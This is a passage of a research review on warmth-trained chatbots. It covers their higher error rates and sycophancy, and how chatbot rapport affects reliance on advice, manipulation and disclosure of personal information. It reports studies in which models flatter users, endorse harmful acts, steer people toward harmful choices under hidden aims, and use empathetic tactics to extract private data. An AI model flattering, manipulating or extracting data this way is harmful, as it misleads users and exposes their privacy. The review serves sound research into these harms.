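The researchers fine-tuned five models on these conversations: Llama-8B and Llama-70B from Meta, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They compared each original with its warm version after two passes through the data. To check that the training had made the models warmer, they used a program that estimates whether a text is more likely to follow "My friend said" or "The stranger said". Human raters also judged the fine-tuned versions warmer.

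Both versions of each model answered four sets of questions. Three sets had 500 questions each, on general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, and the fourth had 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The researchers reworded the medical exam questions as a user might ask them, so "a 15-year-old boy" became "my brother, a 15-year-old".

They then asked the same questions with a remark added. The remark showed that the user was sad, angry or happy, that the user felt close to the chatbot, looked up to it or treated it as a tool, or that a lot or very little depended on the answer. The researchers also ran every version with a false belief added, such as a user asking for the capital of France and saying he thinks it is London. GPT-4o marked the answers, of which there were over 400,000. Two of the researchers also marked a sample of 235. One agreed with GPT-4o on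 90 per cent of them and the other on 86 per cent.

The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives two models' answers to the question of whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model corrected the user, explaining that Hitler killed himself in his Berlin bunker on 30 April 1945. The warm version began, "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together," then said that many people believe he escaped and that declassified American documents support the idea. It admitted there was no definitive proof, but a user who half believed the story would have come away more convinced.

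### How many more errors

Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer on unmodified questions by an average of 7.43 percentage points, after adjustment for differences between models and question sets. The models went from about 19 wrong answers in 100 to about 25. Error rates rose by 8.6 points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge.

The gap in error rates between warm and original models grew to 11.9 percentage points when the user expressed sadness. It shrank to 5.24 points when the user looked up to the chatbot. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points, or 12.1 if the user also expressed an emotion.

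Agreeing with users explains only part of the increase in errors. Most of the increase was there even when users had stated no belief. Users who keep their opinions out of their questions would therefore avoid some of the extra errors, but probably not most of them.

The paper's summary gives a much larger increase, 10 to 30 points, which seems to describe particular models in particular conditions. The university's announcement repeats it as if it were typical. The next table, based on the detailed results in the 2025 version of the paper, shows how many percentage points each model's error rate rose across the four question sets.

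| Model | Nothing added | User sad | False belief | Sad and false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

(The false-belief column averages less than 11 points because the published estimate also covers questions with emotional and other remarks.)

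Most of the increases above 10 points came from Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B. The two Llama models reached 10 only when the user was sad. The largest increase was 27.5 points, so the figure of 30 is either rounded up or comes from a single question set. Seven points is a much better guide for a typical question to a typical model in the study.

Users' sadness widened the gap in Qwen-32B and both Llama models, but narrowed it in Mistral-Small and in GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five. The average of 11.9 points is therefore a poor prediction for any one chatbot. The warm version of Qwen-32B got about half the answers wrong when the user was both sad and mistaken.

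### What the controls ruled out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so the researchers checked several other explanations for the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge (multiple-choice) and school mathematics, except for Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A general loss of ability therefore can't account for most of the errors. Weakened safety training is also an unlikely cause, because warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates.

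The warm models gave shorter answers, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors. After adjustment for length, the gap was still 6.99 points. In other settings, empathy may cause errors by making answers longer. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash edited medical replies to make them more empathetic. A modest increase in empathy preserved more than 90 per cent of the factual content, but an instruction to be extremely empathetic nearly doubled the amount of content and lowered factual precision by 13 points.

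Ibrahim and colleagues also trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with cold replies that were direct, concise and unemotional. Depending on the condition, errors rose by at most 3 points or fell by as much as 13. According to the 2025 version of the paper, they made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If GPT-4o had introduced factual mistakes when writing the warm replies, many should have remained in the cold ones, yet the cold models made few or no extra errors.

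Finally, the researchers asked the original models for warmth in a system prompt. The effect was smaller and less consistent. Qwen-32B's error rate rose by 4.1 points on plain questions and by 10.3 when the user was both sad and mistaken. Llama-70B's error rate fell by 4.4 points on plain questions but rose by 3.7 when the user was both sad and mistaken. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), another study of instructions, reports that giving models more agreeable characters to play was associated with more sycophancy in nine of 13 models, but with less in GPT-OSS 20B.

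### Was it warmth or the retraining?

The *Nature* study included models trained on warm replies and on cold replies, but no control models trained on the original replies with their tone unchanged. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) adds this control for three small models, using 15,870 conversations from the same collection. Training on the unchanged replies often lowered accuracy as much as training on the warm ones. Llama-8B's accuracy on questions about common misconceptions fell from 74 to 65 per cent with either. A DeepSeek model's accuracy on medical questions fell from 68 per cent to 58 per cent with unchanged replies and 59 per cent with warm ones.

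Shi and colleagues attribute the errors to a mismatch between the training data and the tests. They argue that training on long, varied chats makes a model worse at short factual questions, whatever the tone. This objection is serious for small models but weaker for larger ones, because larger models trained to be cold on the same conversations did not become less accurate. However, cold training might have hidden some damage. Llama-70B's accuracy rose by roughly 4 to 8 points after it, so the concise style may have improved accuracy enough to offset harm from the retraining. Training the larger models on unchanged replies would help show whether retraining itself makes them less accurate.

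The newer study also provides little evidence about whether warmth increases sycophancy. In its test, the three models sided with the user more than 90 per cent of the time before any extra training, which left almost no room for an increase.

The rewriting in the *Nature* study may also have changed more than the replies' warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to validate the user's feelings and to offer comfort along with difficult information. A model that learns to affirm how someone feels may also learn to affirm what they believe. The researchers acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may differ in other ways. Their results are best read as the effect of one common way of training models to be warm, and a different way might cause fewer errors.

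### Newer models

All five models in the *Nature* study date from 2024 and are much less capable than current ones. The researchers point out that companies may also balance warmth and accuracy more carefully than a single round of fine-tuning does, but they expect many makers of companion apps to keep using similarly simple methods.

Anthropic has described a similar trade-off between friendliness and sycophancy in its own models. In December 2025 it published a test in which the models had to continue older conversations where Claude might have been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5 per cent and Haiku 4.5 in 37 per cent. Anthropic attributed the results to this trade-off. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which in testing could feel excessive to users. This is Anthropic's interpretation of its own results rather than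 a controlled experiment, though the company knows how it trained each model.

The best evidence on 2026 models comes from Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*. They tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A simulated user sent five messages that pressed for agreement or praise, or shared feelings that called for acknowledgement. An automatic judge scored sycophancy separately from coldness, which covered ignoring or misrepresenting what the user had shared. With an ordinary system prompt, the models were judged sycophantic in 26 to 64 per cent of the conversations designed to test for sycophancy, but seven of the eight were judged cold in no more than 5.5 per cent of the conversations designed to test for coldness.

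Telling the models to put accuracy first made them less sycophantic but colder. GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy failures fell from 27.4 to 3.1 per cent, while its coldness failures rose from 0.9 to 15.5 per cent. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy failures fell from 64.4 to 7.4 per cent and coldness failures rose from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent. With a third prompt, which told the models to be firm about facts and proportionately warm, sycophancy failures fell to 8.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 24.9 per cent for Gemini, and neither model became colder than before.

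Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the third prompt with their own scoring rules in mind, so it might work less well elsewhere. They also favoured scenarios that another model had failed, so the failure rates are higher than ordinary users should expect. Because they did not train any model to be warmer, their study does not repeat the *Nature* experiment. It does show that current models still tend to become less warm when told to be accurate, and that better instructions can prevent much of this loss.

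### Training for warmth without agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but they tested neither idea. One obstacle is that sycophancy has sources besides warmth. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that a small model could learn it from pairs of better and worse answers, even when the data were neutral. Filtering out up to 60,000 examples had only a weak effect.

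Pushing a model away from agreement can also go too far. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that adjusting a model's activations in this way lowered its agreement with well-established facts, including that the Earth is round, by 20 per cent. Ogasawara and colleagues tried to separate warmth from sycophancy mathematically, so that changing one would disturb the other less. With sycophancy held down to 51.5, their method gave a warmth score of 43, compared with 30 for the standard method of adding warmth. Both scores were below the 61.5 the model had before any adjustment.

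A simpler approach is to teach the model when to be warm. In a study that defends empathy, Shi and colleagues built a set of 4,803 training examples with a direct tone for mathematics, a firm one for questions that invite flattery, a professional one for medicine and a warm one for emotional support. They compared it with a version that was warm throughout. On a test of whether models under pressure contradict what they otherwise treat as true, Llama-8B's honesty score fell from 50 to 27 per cent after uniformly warm training, but only to 42 per cent after training with varied tones. The other two models also did worse with uniform warmth. However, models trained with varied tones were usually less empathetic than the uniformly warm ones, and Llama-8B still sided with the user about 90 per cent of the time after the varied training.

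The user's side of the training conversations may also matter. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) trained small models on conversations that paired sceptical users with warm, calming replies. The models stayed warm while refusing more harmful requests, but Cheung and Yang did not test them for agreement with false beliefs.

Anthropic has tried something similar on a commercial model. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when people pushed back. To train Claude to resist this, the company invented relationship conversations with typical forms of pushback, had Claude write two replies to each, and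 used another copy of the model to grade them against the company's written principles for Claude. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was then about half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 in a test that continued real conversations in which earlier versions had given in. Anthropic changed many other things between the two models and says it can't tell how much the new training contributed. The published comparison measures only sycophancy, so it doesn't show whether Opus 4.7 stayed as warm.

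## Whether rapport makes people judge advice less critically

A model that makes more mistakes does more harm if its friendly manner also discourages users from catching them. Asking users whether they trust a chatbot can't establish whether this happens, because their answers may not match whether they follow its advice.

Some experiments have found that rapport makes people judge advice less critically, and others have not. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants to decide on a donation after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but also more sycophantic. The chatbots also shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often. Donation decisions did not differ between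 the three groups. Some advisers may have encouraged people to give more and others to give less, which would hide their influence in the overall result. Even so, there is no sign that people's greater trust in the AI advisers changed what they gave.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave people advice about a quarrel, telling some that a human had written it and others that an AI had. People trusted the adviser less when they thought it was an AI, but the label made no significant difference to how much the same advice swayed them.

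### Measuring how far people follow advice

Psychologists often use a measure called weight of advice, which compares how far a person moved with how far the advice would have taken them:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a man guesses that a car repair will cost £100. A chatbot estimates £160, and he settles on £130. He has moved £30 of the £60 between his guess and the chatbot's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if he had kept his first answer and 1 if he had adopted the chatbot's. A negative value means that someone moved away from the advice. The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first answer, because the formula would divide by zero.

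People usually give their own opinion more weight than an adviser's, so a weight of advice well below 1 is normal. A high weight is a mistake only when the advice is bad. If the repair really costs £160, the man should have accepted the chatbot's figure in full. If it costs £90, his first guess was £10 out and his final one is £40 out. The weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases, but he relied on the chatbot too much only in the second.

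To test whether rapport makes people less critical of advice, researchers would need to give them both good and bad advice, each in a friendly and a neutral tone. The result would be worrying if friendliness made people follow the bad advice more closely.

### Warm wording

*Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* (Oleksa, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, tested whether a chatbot's tone affects how much weight people give its advice. It analysed the answers of 108 people to four moral dilemmas, each answered on a scale from 0 to 100. In one, a junior accountant discovers that her boss and mentor has been misreporting expenses, and participants rated how strongly they thought she should report it. A chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then recommended a position about 15 to 20 points away from theirs and argued for it, and they answered again.

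The chatbot was warm and caring with 37 participants, and formal and impersonal with another 37. With the remaining 34, it used "we" and "us", as if it and the participant were thinking the problem through together. The average weight of advice was 0.26 for the warm version, 0.19 for the formal one and 0.14 for the one that said "we". The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.254).

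The groups were too small to rule out a sizeable effect. The gap between the warm and formal versions has a margin of error of about 0.14, so warm wording may have made no difference or may have doubled the weight people gave the advice.

A more basic problem is that participants did not find the warm version any warmer, rating its warmth 4.04 out of 7 compared with 4.37 for the formal one. Oleksa suggests that even the formal version may have sounded fairly pleasant, or that people now expect chatbots to talk kindly and take little notice when they do. Either way, the experiment tested the effect of telling a chatbot to be warm, and it can't show what would have happened if participants had felt more rapport.

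Warmth appeared to matter to people who were unsure of their first answer, but this result could easily be a fluke. Among the less confident half of the sample, the average weight of advice was 0.28 with the warm chatbot and 0.11 with the formal one. Among the more confident half, warmth made no difference. Oleksa made about 16 comparisons of this kind. If warmth had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would still be about 56 per cent. Most of warmth's apparent advantage also came from the accountant dilemma.

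The idea is still plausible, since people with no firm view have more reason to rely on someone else's. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites earlier work in which warmth nudged people to accept an AI's answers when they were very uncertain. Other findings are mixed. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which people saw warmer chatbots as less risky but were no more willing to accept them.

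People typically took three turns with the warm chatbot in Leiden, compared with one turn with either of the others. But people who took more turns did not give the advice more weight, so a user may enjoy a long conversation without being more inclined to follow the chatbot's advice.

An early trial of the experiment showed that a chatbot's manner can also make people resist. In that trial the chatbot never changed its recommendation, and people moved away from its advice in about 27 per cent of cases. One participant wrote, "If you're being stubborn, then I'll be stubborn too". For the main experiment, Oleksa allowed the chatbot to concede a little when someone raised a new point.

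Even a clear effect of warmth would have shown only that people were easier to persuade, not that they had become worse at judging advice, because the dilemmas had no correct answers.

### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy has clearer effects than warm wording. Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 language models, all now old, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the person's actions 39 per cent of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 percentage points higher. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the community had ruled against the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them. When users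 described deceit, lawbreaking or other harmful acts, the models endorsed the acts 47 per cent of the time.

According to the paper's summary, AI affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. This figure seems to be the average of the three results in percentage points. The rates for the general requests and the harmful acts leave out replies that took no explicit position, which were the majority. A typical model clearly endorsed or rejected the user's behaviour in only about 30 per cent of replies to the general requests. The researchers report that other ways of counting gave the same pattern.

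They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the writer in one of four Reddit quarrels where the community had ruled against the writer but GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

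The table shows the average rating after a sycophantic reply minus the average after a critical one, on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined quarrel, friendly or machine-like tone | Imagined quarrel, human or AI label | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Sycophantic replies made people less willing to make amends, which meant apologising, doing something to improve matters or changing their own behaviour. The effect was smallest when people discussed their own lives, but even then a single conversation lowered their willingness by about 10 per cent. Participants who imagined a quarrel also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a sycophantic one.

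People also preferred the version that took their side. After the live chat, they rated its competence and integrity 8 to 9 per cent higher than people who had talked to the critical version rated that one. Their ratings of how likely they were to use it again for similar questions were also 13 per cent higher, though the researchers did not track whether they came back. Many did not recognise the flattery, and described the sycophantic version as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

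These experiments show that a chatbot's verdict can change how people see a quarrel, and that people think better of a chatbot that takes their side. They do not show that people accept flattery more readily than criticism, because every participant received a verdict for or against them and there was no neutral reply for comparison. The gap between the groups could arise because flattery made people more self-righteous, because criticism made them more contrite, or both. The researchers explain that a neutral comparison is hard to design because people often read neutral replies as approval.

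The first experiment comes closest to the ideal test because it varied tone separately from the quality of the advice, assuming the Reddit community was right about the four quarrels. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in the casual, intimate tone of a close friend. This didn't significantly change how strongly participants felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. So agreement, not friendly wording, explains the change in their judgement. But one written reply about an imaginary quarrel can't create much rapport, and a user who has confided in a chatbot for weeks might react differently.

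In the second experiment, a sycophantic reply swayed participants more when they thought the adviser was more objective. They seem to have taken the reply as an impartial judgment rather than as friendly support, so sycophancy may even work best when it doesn't look like friendship.

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) reports a University of Florida experiment with 224 people that varied compliments and agreement separately. According to the university's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, participants discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that either kept its opinion or changed it to match theirs. People found the chatbot less authentic and trusted it less when it changed its opinion and paid compliments, but found it more authentic and trusted it more when it changed its opinion in a neutral tone. They could often tell when it was trying too hard to please them, but were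 less likely to notice the changes of opinion when it paid no compliments.

The Florida experiment measured trust, so it does not show whether anyone made a worse decision. It suggests that an obvious show of warmth can put people on their guard. This would also help explain why, in Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, agreement raised people's trust in the AI's integrity less when the tone was friendly.

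People can notice that a chatbot is just agreeing with them when the facts show they are wrong. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) reports an experiment with 100 participants, some of whom used a chatbot that agreed with false claims. They chose to rely on it only 58 per cent of the time and said they trusted it less afterwards. Agreement instead raised trust when people discussed their personal conflicts, perhaps because a quarrel has no answer to look up and the other person isn't there to object.

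### Chatbots with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave some chatbots a hidden aim that was bad for the user, whereas the chatbots in the experiments discussed so far had nothing to gain from the user's choice. The 233 participants faced either everyday purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem came with four options, one good and three harmful. The harmful purchases included a product that probably didn't exist, one over budget and one with a low starting price but costly subscription fees. The harmful ways of handling an emotional problem were avoiding it, venting without trying to solve it, and blaming oneself.

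Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns and then rated the options again. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o. One was neutral and tried to help the user. A second had instructions to steer the user towards a particular harmful option and a scoring system that rewarded it for succeeding. A third had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics, including charm and guilt trips.

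The table shows the percentage of cases in which people switched to a harmful option or to the best one, and the percentage of participants who saw the chatbot as helpful.

| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3 | 61.4 | 59.6 |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Purchases: found the chatbot helpful | 97.5 | 86.8 | 78.9 |
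| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| Emotional problems: switched to the best option | 28.2 | 11.7 | 13.0 |
| Emotional problems: found the chatbot helpful | 87.1 | 86.4 | 75.6 |

(For harmful purchases, the paper's summary gives slightly different figures of 35.8 per cent for the neutral chatbot and 62.3 per cent for the one with a hidden aim.)

Following the advice was clearly a mistake in this study, because the researchers had designed the options so that it would leave people worse off. Participants could see the details of every option, and the purchases came with a stated budget, yet the manipulative chatbots talked many of them into a bad choice. Most of these participants later described the chatbot as helpful.

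Rapport does not obviously explain this. The third chatbot relied heavily on tactics that evoke pleasant feelings. One of them, which the researchers call pleasure induction, made up 46 per cent of the tactics it used on emotional problems. But the added tactics did not lead more people to choose badly. In the purchases, 29 per cent of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the chatbot had the list of tactics, compared with 13 per cent when it had only the hidden aim. As in Florida, overdoing the tactics may have made people suspicious.

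However, the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of rapport. The second chatbot also knew the participant's personality traits and was told to consider their emotions and vulnerabilities, so it could be charming without being given a list of tactics. The experiment shows that a ready-made set of tactics added little. To isolate the effect of rapport, the researchers would have needed a manipulative chatbot with a cold manner. The choices were also hypothetical, and people might examine a subscription more carefully if they were paying for it.

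Google DeepMind has run much larger trials with small sums of money at stake. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, or a choice between two investment funds or two food supplements. Some discussed the matter with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. Others read cards that favoured one side. In one version, the researchers told Gemini to use manipulative techniques, and in another they told it not to deceive or invent anything.

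Gemini had the most influence in the investment task. People who talked to it were more likely than those who read the cards to switch to the fund it favoured and to stake a small bonus on their final choice. (The researchers only pretended to invest the money, but participants did not learn this until afterwards.) On public policy, Gemini changed opinions and made people more willing to sign a petition, but not more willing to donate. It had the least influence in the health task, where neither version made people significantly more willing to pay for a trial of the supplement or consult an adviser about it.

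Gemini used manipulative techniques much more often when it was told to. In the policy discussions, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained one, compared with 8.8 per cent when it had only the hidden goal. This rarely made it more successful. Conversations in which it appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, while those in which it tried to make people distrust others or doubt their surroundings were more likely to. These are correlations, and Gemini may have turned to guilt when a participant was already resisting.

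The researchers did not include flattery or friendliness among the eight techniques they counted, and they did not test companionship settings, so the trials provide little direct evidence about rapport. The trials show that a one-sided chatbot can change people's choices without much obvious manipulation. For the investment task, the researchers suggest that talking to the model may have helped people engage with the technical details more deeply than the cards did. If so, the model's apparent usefulness helped make it persuasive.

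### Facts persuade more than listening

The best comparison between rapport-like methods and plain argument comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight strategies, which included simply being as persuasive as possible and offering plenty of facts and evidence.

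The strategy closest to rapport was deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out and listens to the other person's views before making any argument. It did significantly worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. The facts strategy did best, moving people by 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for the plain instruction. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

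Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. This fits the finding from Los Angeles that perceived competence increases trust far more than warmth does. A stream of facts makes a speaker seem knowledgeable, whether or not the facts are right. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other strategies. The false claims did not seem to cause the extra persuasion, since telling a Llama model to make things up did not make it more convincing.

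Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that AI could outdo even elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested this against human experts, including four world debating champions, and found that AI was more persuasive than the experts.

Listening may still work in other conditions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and ten turns at most, so a model that spent several turns asking questions had less time to argue. People may also defend their political opinions more strongly than their choice of savings account. Each experiment tested only a single conversation, so the results can't show what people would agree to after a week of friendly contact.

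GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more so. Some of that advantage could come from a feeling of mutual attention, but a model in conversation can also answer objections and supply more facts. The number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between the experimental conditions. Rapport could explain some of the rest, but this finding is not evidence that it does.

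### An illustration of how uncaught errors add up

None of these experiments measured how often people looked up what a chatbot had told them, but even a moderate fall in checking would matter. Suppose a chatbot gives 20 wrong answers in every 100, and its user checks half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. If every check of a wrong answer reveals the error, she misses 10 errors, and she would miss more if she checked less often.

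Now suppose the company makes the chatbot warmer. Its errors rise to 27.4 in 100, an increase roughly equal to the average that Ibrahim and colleagues measured, and the user becomes comfortable enough to check only 30 per cent of answers. The fall in checking is hypothetical, but the table shows how it would affect the number of errors she misses.

| | Checks 50% of answers | Checks 30% of answers |
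|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong answers in 100 | 10 | 14 |
| 27.4 wrong answers in 100 | 13.7 | about 19 |

The extra wrong answers alone would add 3.7 to the number she misses, and the reduced checking alone would add 4. Together they add about 9, because she also checks fewer of the extra wrong answers.

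## How rapport draws out personal information

Withholding private facts is another defence that rapport can weaken. The woman with the savings account told a chatbot her balance, though she would not have told a stranger on a train. In an experiment with chatbots built to collect personal facts, people rarely lied to the sympathetic one and saw little risk in answering it, though it did not collect the most facts.

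### Reciprocity between people and machines

In conversation, reciprocity means that when one person confides, the other feels free or obliged to do the same. If a man at a dinner party admits that he has lost his job, the woman beside him learns that she can mention such things too, and may feel it would be cold to change the subject. Once both have confided, each has a reason to keep the other's secret. When a chatbot appears to confide and the user responds in kind, only the user has taken a risk.

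People reciprocated with machines long before language models existed. *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) described two experiments on using computers to get intimate information from consumers. In the first, people's willingness to reveal such information depended on reciprocity and on the sequence of the exchange. The second provided evidence that exchanging intimate information with a computer can affect how consumers behave in later interactions. Moon also discussed the implications for marketing.

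Later experiments with chatbots found a similar effect. Oh and colleagues cite work in which users disclosed more after a conversational agent had said something personal. The users were also more satisfied and more willing to use it again. These benefits depended on whether the agent's disclosure was relevant and seemed appropriate.

### Four ways of asking

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, built chatbots whose hidden purpose was to collect personal facts. They randomly assigned 502 people to 12 chatbots, 40 to 45 to each. The chatbots paired each of four strategies with each of three models (a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3, and a small Mistral model). Participants could talk about anything they liked and learned the purpose of the study only afterwards.

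One chatbot had no instructions to collect personal information. A direct one openly asked for personal details throughout the conversation. A third helped with the user's request before asking, on the theory that people will trade privacy for something useful. The empathetic one also helped first, but it expressed sympathy, told short stories about other people's similar experiences, and assured users that it would not judge them and would keep what they said confidential.

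A program then counted the personal facts in each conversation, using 103 categories that ranged from names to credit card numbers. One researcher coded 60 conversations by hand and got largely the same results. The next table compares the four strategies. Its last column covers 40 participants who admitted giving false details and whose answers the researchers could show to be false.

| Strategy | Personal facts disclosed | Perceived privacy risk | Trust | Confirmed false answers |
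|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Close to none | Low | Highest, level with empathetic | 3 |
| Direct | Most, level with help first | High | Lower than harmless or empathetic | 16 |
| Help first, then ask | Most, level with direct | High | Lower than harmless | 17 |
| Empathetic | Fewer than direct or help first, far more than harmless | Lowest of the three that collected data | No significant difference from harmless | 4 |

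("Level with" means that the difference was not statistically significant.)

The paper's summary describes the social strategy as the most effective, although it collected fewer facts than the other two. All three chatbots asked for personal details at about the same rate, so the difference came from how people answered. The count also doesn't measure how private each fact was. People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health or income.

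The empathetic strategy is the most worrying of the three because people did so little to protect themselves against it. With the other two, many participants noticed that the chatbot was trying to get personal information. Participants expressed discomfort in about 34 per cent of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19 per cent of those with the one that helped first. One said, "I felt like I was being interrogated". Some refused to answer, gave only a region or an age range, or made up a name. Many gave the chatbot false details even though they had already given the true ones to Prolific, the company through which the researchers recruited them.

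No one reported discomfort with the empathetic chatbot. Participants found its questions about as relevant and justified as those of the harmless chatbot, and about as few said they had lied to it. One participant compared using it to chatting with a friend and planned to follow some of its advice. True answers are more useful to anyone who wants to exploit personal information, and users who see no difference between a harmless chatbot and one that is collecting data have no reason to invent answers.

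The experiment can't show how much of this was due to strict reciprocity, because the empathetic chatbot differed from the others in several ways. Its stories about other people were the part most like confiding, and the only part that any participants disliked. A few called the stories inauthentic or unnecessary, while nobody complained about the supportive tone. Its questions also followed more naturally from what the user had said. A participant who asked a help-first chatbot about changing jobs expected questions about skills and was annoyed when it asked for a name and age. The timing and relevance of the empathetic chatbot's questions may have contributed as much as its sympathy.

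The large Llama model collected more facts than either of the small ones. Participants noticed that it asked for too much, but they did not consider it riskier or trust it less. The Mistral model often stopped asking after the first few exchanges. Current models follow instructions more reliably and converse much more naturally than all three, so a similar chatbot built today would probably collect more. But participants were in a university study and may have trusted the researchers to look after their data. Each had only one conversation, so the study does not show whether people would become more open or more suspicious over a week.

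### Compared with a form

Zhan and colleagues also tested whether people would give the same kind of information on a plain form. Before the chat began, they asked 50 new participants whether they wanted to provide some personal data in return for a more personal experience. Only 12 (24 per cent) gave any. They compared this with two groups whose chatbots used the large Llama model, in which 39 of 40 people (97.5 per cent) disclosed something to the help-first chatbot and 40 of 43 (93 per cent) to the empathetic one.

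The chatbots also got fuller answers than the form. On the form, one person wrote "I like country music". A participant who asked the empathetic chatbot for honeymoon advice told it that the couple had met at 16 and that one of their mothers still opposed the match. Only three people completed every field of the form, and all three gave false information.

The gap is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't isolate the effect of conversation. The researchers recruited the form group separately rather than assigning people at random, and they chose the two chatbot groups because those had disclosed the most. People using the form could refuse everything by clicking one button to continue without providing data. A chatbot could ask again in the next exchange, and a person who answered even once counted as having disclosed something. A fairer test would randomly assign people to a form or a chatbot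 that asked the same questions and made declining equally easy.

The help-first chatbot, which people found intrusive, did as well as the empathetic one, so the comparison also doesn't show that rapport caused the difference. People may simply find it harder to ignore a question in conversation than an empty box on a page.

### When a machine confides too much

An experiment with an industrial robot arm found the opposite of reciprocity. In *From Small Talk to Rapport*, Pineda, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had 50 people sort plastic pipe fittings for about 17 minutes while the arm sorted pipes and made small talk. The arm said little about itself to half of them, and told the other half about invented experiences and supposed earlier conversations with other people.

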